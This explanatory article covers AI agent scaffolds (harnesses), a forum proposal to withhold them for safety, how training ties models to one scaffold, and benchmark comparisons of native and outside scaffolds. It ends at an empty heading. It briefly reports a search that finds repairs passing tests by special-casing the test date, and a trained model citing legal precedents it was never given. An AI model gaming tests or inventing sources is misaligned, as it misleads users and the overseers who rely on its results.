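# Private scaffolds for AI models: whether developers can withhold them, and what withholding does to competition, misuse and evaluation

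## What a scaffold is and what it would mean to keep one private

A scaffold is the software around an AI language model that supplies its prompts and tools, manages the text it works from, and controls when it continues or stops. Engineers also call it a harness. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. When an AI product opens a file or runs a program, the scaffold carries out the action and passes the result back to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known scaffolds for programming.

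Companies that develop the largest models usually sell access to them through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. Customers who have only API access supply their own scaffold. The developer normally has a scaffold too, and may have trained the model to work inside it. Keeping that scaffold private strictly means only that the developer doesn't disclose its code, prompts or inner workings. The developer could also refuse to let customers use it at all. Participants in a short exchange on an internet forum raised this as a possible safety measure, and it also has obvious commercial appeal.

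AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, calls "scaffolding" a fuzzy term for code built around a language model to extend what it can do. The term usually excludes anything that alters the model's internals, such as fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). AISafety.info also offers a broader definition, under which a scaffold is any structure that calls a language model as a subroutine. By that definition, a ten-line script that asks a model the same question five times and keeps the most common answer is a scaffold. This breadth is a practical problem for anyone who wants to restrict "powerful" scaffolding, because they have to define which scaffolds count as powerful.

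### One task through the loop

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a function that wrongly rejects 29 February as a date. The scaffold first assembles one long text and sends it to the model. The text contains standing instructions, a description of each tool the model may use (such as tools to read a file, edit a file or run a command), and the programmer's request.

The model outputs more text, part of which follows a format that the scaffold recognises as a tool call, in this case a request to run the project's tests. The scaffold extracts the command, runs it on a computer and captures the result, which shows that one test failed and that the failure is in a file called dates.py. It then adds the model's output and the test result to the history and sends the longer history to the model. The model's next output is a call to read dates.py. The one after that is an edit to the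 line that checks for leap years, which the scaffold applies. Another call runs the tests again, and this time they pass. The model then writes a short message to the programmer, and the scaffold stops because the message contains no tool call.

Let $h_t$ be the history after $t$ steps, $M$ the model, and $C$ the scaffold's procedure for choosing and arranging the text that the model receives. Each step produces an output $y_t = M(C(h_t))$. If $y_t$ contains a tool call, the scaffold executes it and adds the output and the tool's result $r_t$ to the history, giving $h_{t+1} = (h_t, y_t, r_t)$. The loop ends when there is no tool call or the run has reached a limit. In this simple arrangement the model keeps nothing between calls, so everything carried from one step to the next is in $h_t$, which the scaffold controls.

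The loop makes the system an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), defines an agent by five operations organised around a goal: perception, keeping track of state, reasoning and deciding, acting, and adapting to feedback. This definition excludes a single call to a model. It also excludes a fixed automation script, because it does not change course when its observations change. The system in the example above, by contrast, would have made a different next edit after a second failed test.

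The same survey describes the built system as a pair, $\langle M, H \rangle$, of a model and a harness. Guo and colleagues divide the harness into six components: an interface for observations, a context manager, a control loop, an interface for actions, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and governance. They argue that an agent's performance is a property of the pairing, so neither half has a fixed quality that one could measure separately. If they are right, the value of a model bought on its own depends on a harness the seller may have kept.

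### The parts of a scaffold

Engineers who build these systems tend to speak of more concrete parts, such as the system prompt and tool definitions. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions at the start of each call, covering which conventions to follow, when to ask the user for permission and how to report results. Tool definitions give each tool's name, the inputs it takes and what it returns. An editing tool can require line numbers, the exact text to replace, or a patch in a particular format, and a model may handle one of these much more reliably than another. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent, an early coding scaffold, with the first empirical demonstration that such choices affect performance. Reworking the interface between model and computer substantially raised the same model's score on SWE-bench, a test built from real software repairs.

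Context management is needed because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and a task that runs for hours generates far more. The scaffold can trim long outputs or drop old ones. It can also use compaction, which replaces a long task history with a shorter state from which the model can continue. In the date example, a compacted history might record that the fault lay in the leap-year check, that the edit is in place and that two tests remain to be run, but leave out the full file listings. If a poor summary omits that one approach has already failed, the agent may well try it again.

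Many models now reason privately before producing the output that the user sees. A related choice is whether to discard this reasoning after each step of a task or carry it forward to the next, which is called retained reasoning. If the reasoning is retained, the call that follows the first failed test starts from the earlier diagnosis and plan. Otherwise the model receives only the record of its actions and their results, and must reconstruct why it took those actions. The loss may be trivial over three or four steps, but it can add up over several hundred.

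Memory here means storage outside the context window, such as a file of notes that the scaffold can load into a later session. Sub-agents are further model calls with their own prompts and histories. One might search a large codebase and return a paragraph to the main agent, so that the main agent doesn't have to hold the whole search in its context. Guo and colleagues report a move towards scaffolds that assign different jobs, such as planning or verification, to different models. In such a system, $M$ stands for a set of models.

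Sampling and selection means making several attempts and keeping one. For example, the scaffold might generate five repairs and choose the one that passes the most tests. This can help a great deal, though AISafety.info warns that heavier search sometimes makes results worse. This happens because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once someone optimises for it. A search over enough candidate repairs may find one that passes by treating the single date in the test as a special case, without fixing the real fault.

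The last part of a scaffold is the stopping rule. The example used the simplest one, where an output without a tool call ends the run. Other rules end the run when it reaches a limit on steps or money, or keep it going until a check has passed. A bad rule either ends the run before the work is finished or lets it continue too long, which wastes money and sometimes undoes a good result.

A competent programmer can write a basic scaffold in an afternoon, but getting all the pieces to suit one another and the model is hard.

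### Where the proposal comes from

*Staged release*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman on the LessWrong forum, and the comments beneath it suggest that a developer might hold back its scaffold for safety. The post starts with GPT-2, a language model whose weights OpenAI released over nine months in 2019. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Alongside the May version, it released a dataset of outputs from all four sizes so that others could train people and software to detect machine-written text. OpenAI called the process "staged release". At the time, the phrase clearly meant publishing a weaker version first and using the interval to notice problems.

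Stein-Perlman observed that the meaning of "staged release" blurred once developers stopped publishing weights and offered their models only through an API. The term now roughly means releasing narrowly at first and using that period to find and fix issues. A developer could start with a weaker model, a small number of users, or the full model with some functions switched off, such as fine-tuning or plugins. Restricting scaffolds is an example of this last approach.

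His own request concerned closed models and misuse by people outside the company. He asked developers to release frontier models initially without access to fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding. He defined a frontier model as one that is plausibly more than trivially better than any already released model at some task useful for misuse. As an alternative, he suggested giving fuller access only to trusted users, or to so few untrusted users that the developer could and did monitor them closely.

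He ranked staged release below most of his other requests to developers, admitted "I just made this up", and had reasonable doubts about it. He thought most releases moved the frontier by small steps, which need little smoothing. A developer also gains little from staging if its tests reliably bring out dangerous capabilities, it leaves a margin for error and it monitors for misuse. His impression was that no company yet did all of this well, which made staged release useful. He added that it would matter more once a modest gain in capability could enable catastrophic misuse, a point he did not think developers had reached when he wrote.

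In the comments, one person objected that the end user normally decides whether to build a scaffold, and the developer has no say. The objector thought preventing users from building one was probably feasible but somewhat challenging, and was not sure how one would even define powerful scaffolding. Another commenter replied that the developer might have a private scaffold that works better with its model than any other in existence, perhaps because it had trained the model to use that one, and could decline to offer it at first. The same commenter questioned whether a developer can give API access to a scaffold and still keep it private, and left the question open.

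An edit to the reply also points to a comment by someone named David, probably the one that makes a different case. That comment says a developer could let people use the model only through an interface it manages, or could offer an API with rate limits, monitoring and suitable terms of service. It argues that either would prevent some forms of scaffolding, and that either makes sense at least briefly, while the developer checks for safety and security problems. Rate limits, for instance, most restrict scaffolds that rely on sampling and selection, since those need many calls for each task.

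Another point in the thread was that staged release rules out publishing the weights straight away. This matters particularly for scaffolds because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model to their own scaffold, and the developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are published.

### Two policies that look alike

The people in this exchange were discussing two different policies, and a request to release a model "without powerful scaffolding" could mean either. With a withheld scaffold, customers get bare API access but not the developer's best scaffold. With product-only access, customers can use the model only inside the developer's scaffold. The managed interface in the comments is product-only access.

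| What the customer gets | Withheld scaffold | Product-only access |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calls to the model through an API | Yes | No |
| Use of the developer's best scaffold | No | Yes, inside the product |
| Freedom to build a different scaffold | Yes | No, beyond the settings the product offers |
| The scaffold's code and prompts | No | Only if the developer publishes them |

If a developer withholds its scaffold, customers can build what they like around the model, but they start without the developer's best tool and can only try to make up the difference with engineering. Product-only access gives them that tool immediately, but they can use it only in ways the product permits, and the developer can observe each step. Concern about what skilled users might build around a model is therefore a reason to favour product-only access. Withholding the scaffold makes more sense if the worry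 is about what the developer has already built.

Secrecy is separate from both. A developer with a product-only policy can publish the scaffold's code and still refuse direct calls to the model. It can also run a private scaffold on its own machines and sell the results, so customers benefit from the scaffold without having it. This partly answers the doubt in the thread, but it also means the developer no longer withholds the scaffold's capability from anyone who can pay.

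### What the proposal needs in order to work

Withholding a scaffold makes a real difference only if the developer's scaffold is clearly better for the model than what customers can already get, it stays hidden, and outsiders can't build one as good themselves.

The developer's scaffold may not always be clearly better. According to AISafety.info, a simple scaffold captures most of the value for most applications, and one simple scaffold can cut error rates by half or more on many types of task. If that is generally true, a developer that keeps an elaborate scaffold private withholds very little. The same article gives counterexamples from narrow fields. In *Minecraft*, a scaffold called Voyager connected GPT-4 to the game's controls, and the resulting agent could make diamond pickaxes from scratch, which people in 2023 considered very difficult for an AI without specific training. FunSearch,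 a scaffold for mathematical search, produced new solutions to the cap set problem in combinatorics that improved on the best human ones. Both were specialised scaffolds around models that nobody had trained to work in them, so they show that a scaffold can matter a great deal for certain tasks, but not how large an advantage a developer gets by training model and scaffold together.

Hiding a scaffold and preventing outsiders from matching it are separate goals, and a developer can fail at one without failing at the other. The scaffold might leak within a week, or it might stay secret while a rival team, using only the API, builds one that works just as well. According to AISafety.info, attempts to do this are inevitable once a model is on the market. Outsiders can start with a working scaffold by modifying an open-source platform such as OpenHands.

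How much secrecy protects a developer's scaffold depends on why the scaffold is better. If it is better because of sound general design, other good engineers can probably find the same design, so secrecy only delays them. If it is better because the model learned that scaffold's particular tool formats and habits, outsiders have to discover those details, which may be hard to guess. Secrecy then protects the advantage more, but the advantage is also more fragile, because anyone who learns the details can copy them without inventing anything.

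How long the three conditions must hold depends on why the developer is keeping the scaffold private. A few weeks is enough if it wants that time to look for problems before a wider release. If it hopes to keep competitors behind it, the conditions must hold for as long as the model is worth selling, and again for the next model.

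## How a model comes to depend on a particular scaffold

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to teach a model to act as an agent. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model needs a scaffold for these attempts, because without one it has no tools to use and no results to react to. The weights therefore adapt to the scaffold as well as the tasks, so a customer who uses the model without that scaffold may get worse performance than the developer measured.

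### Training inside the loop

Take the leap-year repair from the previous section as a training task. The developer has the model attempt it several times from the same starting point. The runs differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A program then gives each run a reward, for instance by checking whether the tests pass. Under group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, the reward $R_i$ of each run counts only in comparison with the mean $\bar{R}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$ of its group:

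$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

The update makes the outputs in runs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those in runs with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Apart from some terms that keep each update small, its direction is

$$\sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log M_\theta\big(y_t^i \mid C(h_t^i)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and the other symbols are those of the loop described earlier. The scaffold's procedure for arranging text, $C$, is inside this expression, so the model practises only on text that this scaffold has arranged.

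$A_i$ is also the same for every step of a run. If the model fixes the leap-year fault after reading files in blocks of 200 lines, the update reinforces that reading habit along with the correct edit, whether or not the habit helped. Over thousands of tasks, the updates to habits that make no difference should roughly cancel out, but habits that suit the scaffold's tools are reinforced overall because they raise the success rate inside that scaffold.

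A reward can also target the scaffold's format directly. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran eight attempts per task, gave 10 points for success and took off 0.1 for each invalid action. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards differ only because of invalid actions, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma_R$, makes those small differences as large as a difference between success and failure would have been. On that task the model learns little except how to make valid calls in this scaffold.

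Many developers of open models rely on supervised fine-tuning, instead of reinforcement learning or before it. They record successful runs, often by a stronger model, and train their own model to reproduce the outputs. This can create the same dependence, because the recorded outputs follow the conventions of the scaffold used in those runs.

### Where the dependence enters

A model can come to depend on the format its scaffold uses for editing files. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training on code changes in two formats. One gives the text to find and the text to replace it with, and the other is the standard "diff", which lists removed and added lines. The Qwen team used both so that the model could work with different styles of editing. A model trained on only one format might understand a bug and still write an edit that a new scaffold can't apply.

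Tool calls can fail in the same way. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) ran several open models in scaffolds that were new to them. SWE-Lego solved 52.6% of a set of software repairs in OpenHands, the scaffold its developers had trained it in, but only 8.4% in OpenCode. OpenCode could not parse SWE-Lego's tool calls, and most of its runs contained no usable action. Two other models had learned to work with a context length that conflicted with a fixed limit in Claude Code, and their requests failed until the researchers adjusted for it. The researchers also tried to run other models in OpenAI's Codex, which uses a different OpenAI interface from the one their software used. Codex stopped responding after 10 to 18 exchanges and produced no repairs.

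Faults like these are easy to notice, and a competent engineer can often fix them with a small translation program. A model could also come to depend on having its reasoning retained, which is harder to notice. If the training scaffold always carried the model's private reasoning from one step to the next, the model had no need to write its plan into its visible output. A scaffold that discards the reasoning then loses the plan after each step, without producing an error message.

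Shortening long histories carries a similar risk, since a model can come to depend on summaries that reliably contain certain things, such as a list of failed approaches. But a model doesn't always need training with a particular method of shortening to benefit from it. In *HarnessBridge* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a small separate model to decide which parts of a history to keep, compress or drop, then used it to shorten histories for larger commercial models that had never worked with it. GPT-5.4 solved 53.9% of tasks with or without the small model, but read about 90% less text with it.

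Planning habits are less specific than any of these. Thangarajah and colleagues note that Claude Code and OpenCode plan in a separate phase, OpenHands plans throughout the run, and mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that offers only shell commands, has no planning structure. A model trained in one of these scaffolds learns when to stop exploring and start editing, how finely to divide the work, and what to do after a failure.

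Even the developer's own product may differ from the scaffold used in training. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026), an engineer's essay, argues that the two should increasingly be separate, because a product needs approval steps, restricted credentials, audit logs and a way to shut the agent down. These are much less necessary in training. Customers of the official product may therefore also be using the model in conditions somewhat different from those it was trained in.

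### Separating a good scaffold from a well-matched one

A high score in the developer's scaffold could mean that the scaffold is good in general or that it suits this model in particular. A simple additive model separates the two. For model $m$ and scaffold $s$,

$$\text{score}(m,s) = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all the pairings tested, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average lies above or below $\mu$, and $\beta_s$ is the same for the scaffold. The model–scaffold interaction, $\gamma_{ms}$, is the remaining part of the score, which is specific to this pairing.

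The numbers in the following table are invented. Company A makes Model A and a scaffold for it, and a competitor makes Model B. The last two columns show two possible effects of Company A's scaffold.

| Invented scores (%) | Neutral scaffold | A's scaffold, if it helps every model | A's scaffold, if it helps only Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 40 | 50 | 40 |

If the scaffold helps every model, the average score over the four pairings is 50, Model A adds 5 points and Company A's scaffold adds 5. These sum to the observed 60, so the interaction is zero. If the scaffold helps only Model A, the average is 47.5, Model A adds 7.5 and the scaffold adds 2.5. These sum to 57.5, and the interaction is the 2.5 points needed to reach 60. A quicker test is to take Model A's gain from the scaffold and subtract the other model's gain. The result is $(60-50)-(50-40)=0$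 if the scaffold helps both models and $(60-50)-(40-40)=10$ if it helps only Model A.

Company A's scaffold might help every model or only Model A. Nobody can tell which by testing Model A alone, because it gains ten points either way. The difference matters a good deal for secrecy, because if the competitor obtained the scaffold, Model B would gain ten points in the first case and nothing in the second.

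*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes an automated search that repeatedly rewrites a coding scaffold and keeps the better versions. With a Qwen model, the scaffold it found scored 78.3%, against 73.3% for one found by a competing search method. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same two scaffolds scored 66.7% and 60.0%. The lead was 5.0 points with Qwen and 6.7 with DeepSeek, so nearly all of it came from the scaffold. Neither model had trained in either scaffold, so this result doesn't cover the case where the developer also adapts the model.

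Wang and colleagues report a larger interaction between model and scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, moving from a scaffold called Terminus 2 to mini-swe-agent lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score by only 1.1 points (30.3% to 29.2%) but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's by 7.9 (19.1% to 11.2%). A model also doesn't always do well in its own maker's scaffold. Across five hand-built scaffolds, the Qwen model's lowest score on the same tasks was 24.7%, in Qwen's own coding scaffold. *Agent Harness Engineering*, another engineer's essay, says that training does couple models to their scaffolds, yet it also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse in Claude Code than in a custom scaffold.

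### A controlled experiment

Comparisons between commercial products can't isolate the effect of training, because outsiders don't know how the developer trained the model. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by training small open models themselves and changing only the scaffold. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating a mug and putting it on a table, and turned its actions into 13 tools. They used 3,553 tasks for training and 274 for testing.

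They built three scaffolds. The plain one describes each tool in one line and returns only what the agent observes. The middle one also lists the tools that are valid at each moment. The rich one adds an explanation of when each tool works and states what the agent is carrying. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in each scaffold, using GRPO and GiGPO, a related algorithm that also gives credit to individual steps. The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed.

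| Model and training | Plain scaffold throughout | Middle scaffold throughout | Rich scaffold throughout | Trained in plain, tested in rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 1.3 | 3.3 | 13.9 | – |
| 3B, GRPO | 56.0 | 61.7 | 69.7 | 59.6 |
| 3B, GiGPO | 65.6 | 83.2 | 82.1 | 67.6 |
| 7B, untrained | 7.4 | 16.1 | 29.0 | – |
| 7B, GRPO | 55.6 | 76.2 | 77.9 | 55.4 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 81.0 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 82.2 |

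The dependence is clearest in the 7B model. Before training, moving it from the plain scaffold to the rich one raised its score by 21.6 points. After GRPO training in the plain scaffold, the same move barely changed its score (55.6% to 55.4%), although an identical model trained in the rich scaffold reached 77.9%. The model trained in the plain scaffold seems to have learned a way of working that didn't use the extra information. Across all combinations, adding a better scaffold only after training left the agent between 3.4 and 22.5 points behind one that had trained with it.

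Kim and colleagues also tried further training in the new scaffold, using a fifth of the original training budget. For the 3B model trained with GiGPO, this raised the score in the rich scaffold from 67.6% to 75.9%, which was 6.2 points below the model trained there from the start. Someone who holds a model's weights can therefore undo part of the mismatch, but a customer with only API access can do so only if the developer also sells fine-tuning.

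The other half of the experiment kept the scaffold's style and changed its tools. A mild change renamed them, so that "Go" became "NavigateTo". A stronger change merged the 13 tools into five, with an extra field to specify the action. The 7B model trained with GRPO in the plain scaffold still scored 54.3% with the new names, but only 2.7% with the merged tools, below the untrained model's 13.5%. With GiGPO, the model trained in the plain scaffold fell from 81.0% to 33.2%, while the one trained in the rich scaffold fell only from 86.9% to 69.6%. The plain-scaffold model often called tools that didn't exist but had plausible names, such as "GoTo", and 81.2% of its calls had an invalid format. A smaller version of the test on WebShop, a simulated online shop, showed the same pattern.

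However, with GRPO and merged tools, the 7B model scored higher when trained in the middle scaffold (63.6%) than in the rich one (53.0%). The simulator also supplied the list of valid tools, and a scaffold for real software work has no such perfect source. More important for withheld scaffolds, the researchers always tested the models trained in the rich scaffold with that scaffold still in place, whereas a customer with bare API access would have to run a model trained in an elaborate scaffold in a plainer one.

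It is also unclear how far the results apply to the largest models. GPT-5 Mini, which Kim and colleagues tested without further training, gained 40.2 points from the rich scaffold, much more than either small model. Stronger models may therefore make better use of a good scaffold. But Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, found that sensitivity to the scaffold doesn't rise or fall steadily with a model's capability.

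### Moving between coding scaffolds

Thangarajah and colleagues tested four open models that other teams had fine-tuned, along with their base models, in four scaffolds that programmers use. They ran the tests on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench repairs.

| Tasks solved (%) | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, base model | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
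| SWE-Lego, trained in OpenHands | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA, trained by another method | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1, trained on several formats | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base model | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, trained in OpenHands | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The best and worst scaffolds differ by 21.0 and 13.6 points for the two base models, and by 27.8 to 44.2 points for the fine-tuned ones. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning widened the gap. The Nebius model's results fit this conclusion well, with gains over its base model of 24.5 points in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-swe-agent.

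The other rows fit this pattern less well. SWE-Lego gained more in mini-swe-agent (29.6 points), which was new to it, than in OpenHands (23.6). The Qwen3-32B base model scores 72% lower in its worst scaffold than in its best, and SERA only 51% lower. Other teams had published most of the OpenHands scores, while the researchers ran the remaining tests themselves, and this difference may exaggerate the advantage of OpenHands. The fine-tuned models beat the base model in every pairing except SWE-Lego with OpenCode. So fine-tuning mostly taught these models to repair software, and some of what they learned worked better in familiar scaffolds.

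Training in several scaffolds at once has so far been only a partial remedy. Nex-N1 did equally well in OpenHands and Claude Code but lost around half its score or more in the other two scaffolds. The Qwen team gathered training runs from six scaffolds, including Claude Code and OpenHands, and found that more training in one scaffold steadily improved results in that scaffold but carried over only weakly to others. Training in SWE-agent helped moderately in OpenHands, but training in OpenHands helped little in SWE-agent, which the team attribute to OpenHands being highly specialised for software repair. If they are right, the more closely a developer fits its private scaffold to one kind of work, the less its model's training will help customers who use a different scaffold.

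Thangarajah and colleagues tried teaching planning instead. They fine-tuned another Qwen model on 576 successful runs from Claude Code, each with a written plan followed by the repair. Without being asked for a plan at test time, the model improved from 42.8% to 52.8% in Claude Code, from 46.0% to 47.6% in OpenCode and from 35.4% to 39.2% in mini-swe-agent. Some of the benefit carried over to the other scaffolds, and the researchers regard planning as a skill that transfers, but most of the benefit stayed in Claude Code, which had supplied the training runs. The gain in OpenCode amounts to eight tasks out of 500. The model also scored 54.6% in a newer version of Claude Code with changed tool definitions, so an ordinary update to a scaffold need not make the model worse at using it.

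### When the model absorbs the scaffold

In the same experiments, the original model scored 57.8% in Claude Code when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its plan, and the fine-tuned model scored 55.8% with a plan it wrote itself. A model can get much the same help from outside or from its own weights, and a developer can deliberately move that help from one to the other.

When a model is trained by reinforcement learning inside a scaffold, the scaffold's text is always present, so the model can learn to rely on it. To make the model absorb the scaffold's procedure instead, the developer trains it without the scaffold to match the behaviour that the scaffold would have produced.

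Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026) used a scaffold to train Qwen3-8B in *Training with Harnesses*. For legal questions and chemical reactions, the scaffold found similar past examples, had the model draft an answer, then looked up examples for and against the draft before the model decided. During training, one copy of the model answered from the bare question. A frozen copy was also given the material gathered by the scaffold and assigned probabilities to each word of that answer. The update moved the first copy's probabilities towards those of the frozen copy.

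On the chemistry test, the original model scored 30.1% alone and 79.0% in the scaffold. The trained model scored 90.8% alone and 83.6% when put back in the scaffold. On predicting criminal charges, the scaffold raised the original model's score from 55.3 to 60.2 but lowered the trained model's from 69.5 to 68.4. In competition mathematics, where the scaffold separated planning from solving, putting the trained model back in the scaffold made almost no difference.

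Absorbing the procedure doesn't explain all of this. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the scaffold reached 90.0% on the chemistry test, nearly as high. The mathematics scaffold had access to reference solutions during training, and Zhao and colleagues report each method's best score over the course of training, which overstates the performance of all of them. Still, the model clearly absorbed something from the scaffold into its weights. By the end of training, it cited a specific past case in 97.5% of sampled legal answers, although it had been given none. It had learned the form of the scaffold's argument without the library of examples behind it, so a user would have no reason to trust the precedents.

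Two papers from September 2026 extend the idea. *Harness-Zero* uses an automated search to improve a scaffold, then gives a version of that scaffold to a separate agent that guides the student model during training. The student keeps the gains when it later runs in an ordinary scaffold. *Scale and Selection* records robot-control runs made with an improved scaffold and trains a single model on them that works without it. The robot model's place on a public leaderboard had not yet been verified when the paper appeared.

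A developer that does this gives up some secrecy, since any customer with bare API access gets the absorbed procedure. Zhao and colleagues argue, however, that a model can absorb a way of working, such as planning first or checking a draft, but not live access to anything outside itself. Someone still has to supply the software that runs the tests, opens the files and looks things up.

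## How much a developer's own scaffold raises measured performance

Researchers measure what a developer's own scaffold adds by running one model on the same tasks in that scaffold and in someone else's. Several teams have done this with commercial models, and in most cases the developer's scaffold had an advantage too small to distinguish from chance. In one exception the advantage was very large, and some widely repeated figures suggest a second exception.

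### Native scaffolds against outside ones

In February 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a comparison of its usual scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. Some readers had doubted METR's results because they expected Claude Code and Codex to do much better, given the work that had gone into them. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR normally uses two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe uses one model call to advise on strategy, several to propose actions and several more to compare the proposals, and then carries out only the top-rated action. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier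 runs of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. A bootstrap sample is an artificial set of results drawn at random from the real ones with replacement, so some results appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher calculates both scaffolds' time horizons for each sample. If the developer's scaffold were clearly better, it would have the longer horizon in nearly every sample, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is 97.5%. Claude Code's result is close to a coin toss. With GPT-5, Triframe had the longer horizon in about 85% of samples, which favours METR's scaffold but isn't conclusive. Neither percentage measures the size of the difference.

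METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million, whichever scaffold they ran in. Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

A more serious gap is that METR tested GPT-5 in Codex but not GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI tuned for that scaffold. METR's researcher thought GPT-5-Codex might well do better in Codex but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon, which still leaves room for a large gain. However, METR had also tried Codex while evaluating a later tuned model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and had seen no major improvement over its own scaffolds.

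*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared scaffolds on 80 private programming tasks that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Opus 4.8 attempted each task twice in Anthropic's agent software kit, GPT-5.5 did the same in OpenAI's Codex kit, and both models also attempted each task twice in a neutral scaffold called deepagents. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's kit, 1.25 points lower than its 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's kit, 1.25 points higher than its 54.4% in deepagents.

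To choose the 80 tasks, Arjmandi first ran all 256 of his tasks once with each model in its native scaffold. He kept all 24 tasks that only one of the two systems had solved, then added 28 that both had solved and 28 that both had failed. Those 24 tasks made up 9% of the full set but 30% of the final one, so the averages don't describe programming work in general.

The Opus average also combines two opposite results. On 61 tasks from real code repositories, the native scaffold trailed by 9.0 points (37.7% to 46.7%). On 19 programming-contest problems, it led by 23.7 points (84.2% to 60.5%). These almost cancel when weighted by the number of tasks. Arjmandi had originally planned to check whether any advantage would be concentrated in one type of task, but he chose this split after seeing the data and treats it as a pattern for someone else to test. GPT-5.5 showed no similar split. It solved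 every contest problem in both scaffolds, and its native scaffold led by 1.6 points on the repository tasks.

The measured gap also depends on the scoring rule. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and graded whatever the agent had written by then. Opus 4.8 hit this limit in 32 of 160 runs in deepagents and only once in its native scaffold, and 11 of those 32 unfinished runs contained a correct repair. An earlier version of his protocol would have counted those 11 as failures, putting the native scaffold ahead by five to six points, although 80 tasks are probably too few to establish a lead of that size. A customer who wants an agent to finish unattended might reasonably prefer the stricter rule.

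Native scaffolds may save money as well as time. Arjmandi estimates that with Opus 4.8, each solved task cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in deepagents as in the native scaffold. With GPT-5.5, it cost 1.2 times as much. The GPT-5.5 estimate is fairly reliable, because his totals for the OpenAI account came within 4% of the amount billed. The Opus estimate is less certain, because 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no usage record. Depending on which scaffold accounted for the missing spending, the true ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3. The first version of the paper reported larger ratios, which he withdrew because his software had counted some of deepagents' input twice.

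*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports a larger test that included Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and in two outside scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 391 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode. On the benchmark's 45 hardest repairs, it solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs of Claude Code, compared with 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 in DeepSeek's own command-line scaffold and between 19 and 23 in the other three scaffolds.

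| Model and native scaffold | Outside scaffold | Tasks | Native lead (points) | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Anthropic's kit | deepagents | 80 | -1.25 | -10.0 to +7.5 (95%) | Arjmandi |
| GPT-5.5, Codex kit | deepagents | 80 | +1.25 | -4.4 to +6.9 (95%) | Arjmandi |
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | 391 | +2.0 | +0.4 to +3.9 (90%) | Liu and Han |
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | OpenCode | 391 | +1.8 | +0.2 to +3.5 (90%) | Liu and Han |

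Claude Code's lead in the last two rows is no longer statistically significant once Liu and Han correct for the number of comparisons they made. If the lead is real, it still matters, because Opus 5.5 fails so few of these tasks that a two-point gain would remove more than a quarter of its failures. But a customer with bare API access to Opus 5.5 would probably lose no more than about four points on this kind of work by using a free scaffold instead of Claude Code.

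Customers can already use every native scaffold in these tests. If Anthropic or OpenAI has a better one internally, outsiders can't test it, so the results put no upper limit on what a withheld scaffold might add. They do show that the developers' published work on scaffolds has added little accuracy. With Opus 5, a year-old release of Claude Code came within one task of the current release on the 45 hardest repairs. Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, in which the updates brought no significant gain with the model held fixed and nearly doubled the number of tokens used.

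### The CORE-Bench exception

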